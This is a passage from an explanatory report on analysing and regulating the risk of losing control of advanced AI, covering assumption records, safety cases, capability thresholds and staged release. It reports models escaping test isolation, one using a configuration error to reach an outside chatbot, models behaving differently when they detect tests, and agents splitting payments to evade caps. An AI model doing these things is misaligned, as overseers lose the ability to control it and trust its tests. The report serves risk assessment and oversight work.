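The remedy is to write the expectations down first. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each number in a model, together with the evidence for them and the analyst's confidence. The analyst can then name the observation that would overturn each assumption, and say what would have to change. A company that tests agents might keep a record like this:

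| Assumption | Observation that would overturn it | What the analyst must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test cannot reach the internet | Any connection to an outside system | The description of the test domain and every result that relied on it |
| Runs are independent | Agents exchange messages or files | The clean-test bound, counting groups of agents instead of runs |
| Every task has a permitted solution | Experts cannot find one | Failure rates, with a separate rate for impossible tasks |
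| Monitoring misses one attempt in ten | It misses five or more of 20 staged attempts | Every path that includes monitoring |
| Agents behave the same in tests and in real use | They break rules more or less often when they mention a test | Any estimate for real use based on test results |

The fourth row gives a specific number to prevent arguments later. If monitoring missed one attempt in ten, it would miss five or more out of 20 only about 4 per cent of the time. An analyst who saw that many misses would have good reason to abandon the assumption.

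Observations should be able to lower an estimate as well as raise it. Mythos 5.1 never tried to get past the limits of its environment in the programming tasks, which is a reason to lower the estimate for the newer model. The estimate should not fall to zero, because 150 runs without an attempt, for example, would still be consistent with a rate of about 2 per cent.

Some events should trigger a review even if they do not contradict a recorded assumption. Jackson and colleagues list the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack and the results of a new capability test. They prefer using such triggers to relying on a fixed timetable alone, which can leave an analysis out of date when AI is advancing quickly and waste effort when little has changed. The people who built an analysis may be slow to admit that one of these events has happened, so someone else should watch for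 them. Schuett describes internal auditors who report to a company's board rather than its managers and can tell the board when a method for evaluating risks is flawed.

A fixed review date is still useful as a backstop, because an event can trigger a review only if somebody notices it. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators. For those seven months, anyone assuming the tests were offline would have had no reported incident to prompt a review. A scheduled search of old transcripts could have found it sooner.

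## Deciding on an incomplete analysis

Even a well-checked analysis of AGI omits some scenarios and uses disputed numbers, but people still have to make decisions with it. How much the gaps matter depends on the decision. A company may be deciding which safeguard to buy first, whether to start a training run or whether to release a finished model. A legislature may be setting a limit for every future system.

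### What each decision needs

Imagine two models of the chance that people lose control of an AI system within ten years:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 10% | 0.1% |
| Better monitoring | 5% | 0.06% |
| Tighter limits on access | 7% | 0.08% |
| More staff training | 9.5% | 0.095% |

The models' estimates of total risk differ by a factor of 100, but monitoring ranks first in both. A company that can afford only one of these safeguards can therefore choose monitoring without settling which model is right. Deciding whether monitoring is worth its price is harder, because it reduces risk by 5 percentage points in model A and by only 0.04 in model B.

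If the legal limit were 1 per cent, whether the system complied would depend on which model is right. Under model A, it would exceed the limit even with any one of the safeguards in place, while under model B it would comply with no safeguards at all. To be confident that the system complies, a regulator needs an upper bound on the risk. If both models are plausible, that bound is at least 10 per cent, and a scenario missing from both could raise it.

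When an analysis cannot show whether a system's risk is above or below a legal limit, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the limit is 1 per cent, the system stays off the market when the developer must show that the risk is lower, but goes on sale when the government must show that it is higher. A legislature that sets a limit without assigning the burden of proof leaves the most important part of the decision open.

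### Acting early or waiting

Decision-makers with an incomplete analysis can act on it or wait for a better one. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on early evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but one that waits for firm evidence may act too late.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new kind of agent is dangerous. A safeguard that costs $1 billion would remove the danger, and in a year's time tests will show whether it exists. If the agent is dangerous and has no safeguard, there is a 20 per cent chance that it does $50 billion of damage during that year. Acting now costs $1 billion. Waiting costs, on average:

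0.1 × (0.2 × $50 billion + $1 billion) = $1.1 billion

The second term in the brackets is the price of the safeguard, which the government would buy once the tests had confirmed the danger. Acting now is slightly cheaper than waiting. If the chance of damage during the year were 10 per cent instead of 20, waiting would cost $0.6 billion and be the better choice.

The answer depends on how quickly harm could arrive compared with the evidence, and nobody knows either speed for AGI. The calculation also assumes that a year of testing would settle the question, which it may not if models detect the tests.

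A temporary measure can ease the dilemma if people use the time to gather evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's staff can still use the model for safety and security research during that time.

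Such a wait would let analysts examine a real model before it influenced its successor. Even 90 days may be too short, since Anthropic took seven months to discover its January 2026 incident.

### What the law requires

Some laws already require companies to assess catastrophic risks, but they leave the method largely to the companies. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for companies to model systemic risks, including loss of control, using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these methods and that specialists have not agreed on any. One company could submit a fault tree without numbers and another a simulation with 1,000 runs, and a regulator would have little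 basis in the Code for judging which was adequate.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only incidents of the kinds listed in the Act count, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

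In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this definition specifies the damage but not the probability. One company might consider a risk material at one in 100, and another at one in 100,000. The words "single incident" also exclude a gradual loss of control, in which no single event has to harm 50 people.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with both laws in mind. The framework's risk assessment covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models its staff use internally, so analysts have a finished model to test. The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion do not help them decide what to assume about a model that does not exist yet.

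Similar figures appear in a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in harm. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) adds that the danger would have to be imminent, and reports that critics objected that companies would be dictating acceptable body counts.

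A figure can be a good trigger for assessment but a poor condition for blocking a model. Requiring too many assessments does little harm because they are fairly cheap. To block a model under the draft, a government would have to show that catastrophe was close, which is very difficult when nobody knows how people will use the system. Amodei's November outline is broader. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the outline would let the government block releases and internal training that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined administrative process. The outline would still need a definition of "unacceptable".

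### Thresholds for probability and capability

Companies and regulators have four main ways to turn an analysis into a decision, and the missing specification causes a different problem for each:

| Way of deciding | What the decision-maker asks | What is hard to know about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | Is the chance of a given harm below a set figure? | A reliable upper bound |
| Capability threshold | Can the system do a particular dangerous thing? | Which abilities will turn out to be dangerous |
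| Safety case | Does the evidence support the argument that the system is safe enough? | Whether the argument covers every route to harm |
| Staged deployment | Did the last stage go well enough to start the next? | Whether the system will behave the same way with more access |

Probability thresholds are the most direct because they concern the harm itself. They work best where past cases provide a baseline, as with the Bayesian-network thresholds for phishing. Without a baseline, models A and B disagree again.

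A developer can set a capability threshold without listing the system's uses. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

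In August, before that finding, OpenAI had warned that Astra might reach the threshold and had paused some training. A developer can thus take precautions based on a forecast of capability, before anyone has a complete description of the model.

The weakness of capability thresholds is that someone has to choose the dangerous capabilities in advance. A threshold for hacking does not protect against a system that is dangerous because it can persuade people. Thresholds also need updating. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered its own rules outdated and was rewriting them.

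A more general measure would avoid naming each danger. OpenAI has proposed limits that all leading developers would share, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open the threshold and the test for passing it. Perplexity could show that a model is more capable than the last one, but two models with the same score might be dangerous in different ways.

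### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer might argue that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

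A developer can partly get round the missing specification by basing the argument on the model's surroundings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) takes this approach to research. The company does not think it can yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm, so during training it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It restricts the model's permissions, runs the model's work on virtual machines and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of this isolated environment.

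Engineers can inspect these barriers before the new model exists, which they cannot do with its goals. But the evidence about the barriers comes from models that have already tried to escape, and the developer is training the new one to be more capable than those models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not claim its barriers are impossible to breach.

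A statement in a safety case can also be true without addressing the relevant risk. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. In September 2026, a model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. Most of the delay came before anyone gave the instruction to halt, so the 35-second figure does not cover it. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

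Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases cannot replace risk models, because safety cases are not meant to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity. A safety case about network barriers might be sound and still leave out an employee who copies the AI model's code to a connected laptop. Analysts who built a risk model by working backwards from the harm would be more likely to include that employee.

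### Releasing a system in stages

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. Models used by employees can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so at that stage OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, monitoring and software that blocks dangerous requests. Before a public release, OpenAI examines the alerts raised during internal use. It has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

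Releasing a system in stages gradually fills in the specification. During internal use, analysts can see what people ask the system to do and how it behaves with real equipment, and revise their risk model before more people have access.

The more tasks a developer adds in one step, the more failures it should allow for. By the 3/n rule for clean test runs, a developer that has seen n tasks without a failure should allow for as many as 3m/n failures in the next m tasks. After 100,000 clean tasks, it should allow for up to three failures if it moves to another 100,000, and up to 300 if it moves straight to 10 million.

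That may be a sensible way to introduce an office assistant, since staff can correct the first few mistakes and learn from them. It does not work for irreversible failures, because even the cautious schedule allows for three. The calculation also assumes that the system fails at the same rate in both stages. Wider access could give it new opportunities to cause harm, and a system that was hiding its goals might behave well until those opportunities arose.

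### Guarantees against the worst events

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each combines guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. They propose the same combination for advanced AI. In one version, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance before certifying a system. Touzet and colleagues leave the level of those limits to policymakers.

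A guarantee is attractive for AGI because it does not depend on a disputed probability, but it requires a precise statement of what must not happen and under what conditions. Touzet and colleagues accept that the opacity of current models is an obstacle to proofs about the AI itself, and call for research into AI with components that people can verify.

It is easier to guarantee something about the agent's surroundings. The housing association's bank, for example, could refuse any payment above £500 that the manager has not approved. Engineers might be able to prove that the bank's software always enforces this rule, and the proof would hold for any agent, however capable, that could not alter the software. The association could still lose money, because the agent might split a false invoice for £5,000 into ten payments of £500 or persuade the manager to approve it. A cap of £500 a day on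 all the agent's payments would limit losses through those payments to £182,500 a year, but it would also stop the agent from paying larger legitimate bills, such as one for a new boiler.

"People will never lose control of this system" is much harder to state in a form that can be proved. Somebody would have to define control, then describe how users, companies and governments would react to whatever the system did. AI systems are now very good at mathematical proofs and may help with this one, but people would still have to check that the formal statement matched what they meant.

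Guarantees seem possible for particular actions and connections, but not for the overall effects of a general system with wide access. They are most useful when people also restrict the system's domain. A regulator might require proof that an AGI cannot operate a particular weapon, and still need to estimate how likely it is to cause harm by persuading people who can operate that weapon.

### Assessing a model before training

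Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. At the start of training, an assessor can examine the planned computing power, the data, the barriers and the list of people with access, but can only forecast the model's abilities.

An assessor could deal with this by giving conditional approval. The company would state the highest level of capability its safeguards can handle, and would have to stop and reassess if tests during training showed that the model had passed it. Two of Amodei's other principles would support this. One is to set capability thresholds beyond which a company cannot continue training or deploy the model unless safety has improved to match. The other is to place outside evaluators inside companies, with roughly the same access as employees, so that a company could not easily overlook a crossed threshold.

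In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, by asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This objection to self-regulation is especially strong when an analysis is incomplete, because the gaps leave so much to judgement. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

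Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed the safety rules. Liability is useful when the specification is missing because nobody has to list the hazards beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports liability but thinks it is not enough on its own, because there would be nobody left to sue after an extinction.

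Mowshowitz's main criticism is of Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks very small. He says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent under careless development. If Amodei is right, careful work might reduce it to 0.1 per cent, but if Mowshowitz is right, it might still be 6 per cent. An audit of whether companies had followed good practice would give the same result in both cases, so a regulator would also need evidence about the dangers that good practice fails to prevent.
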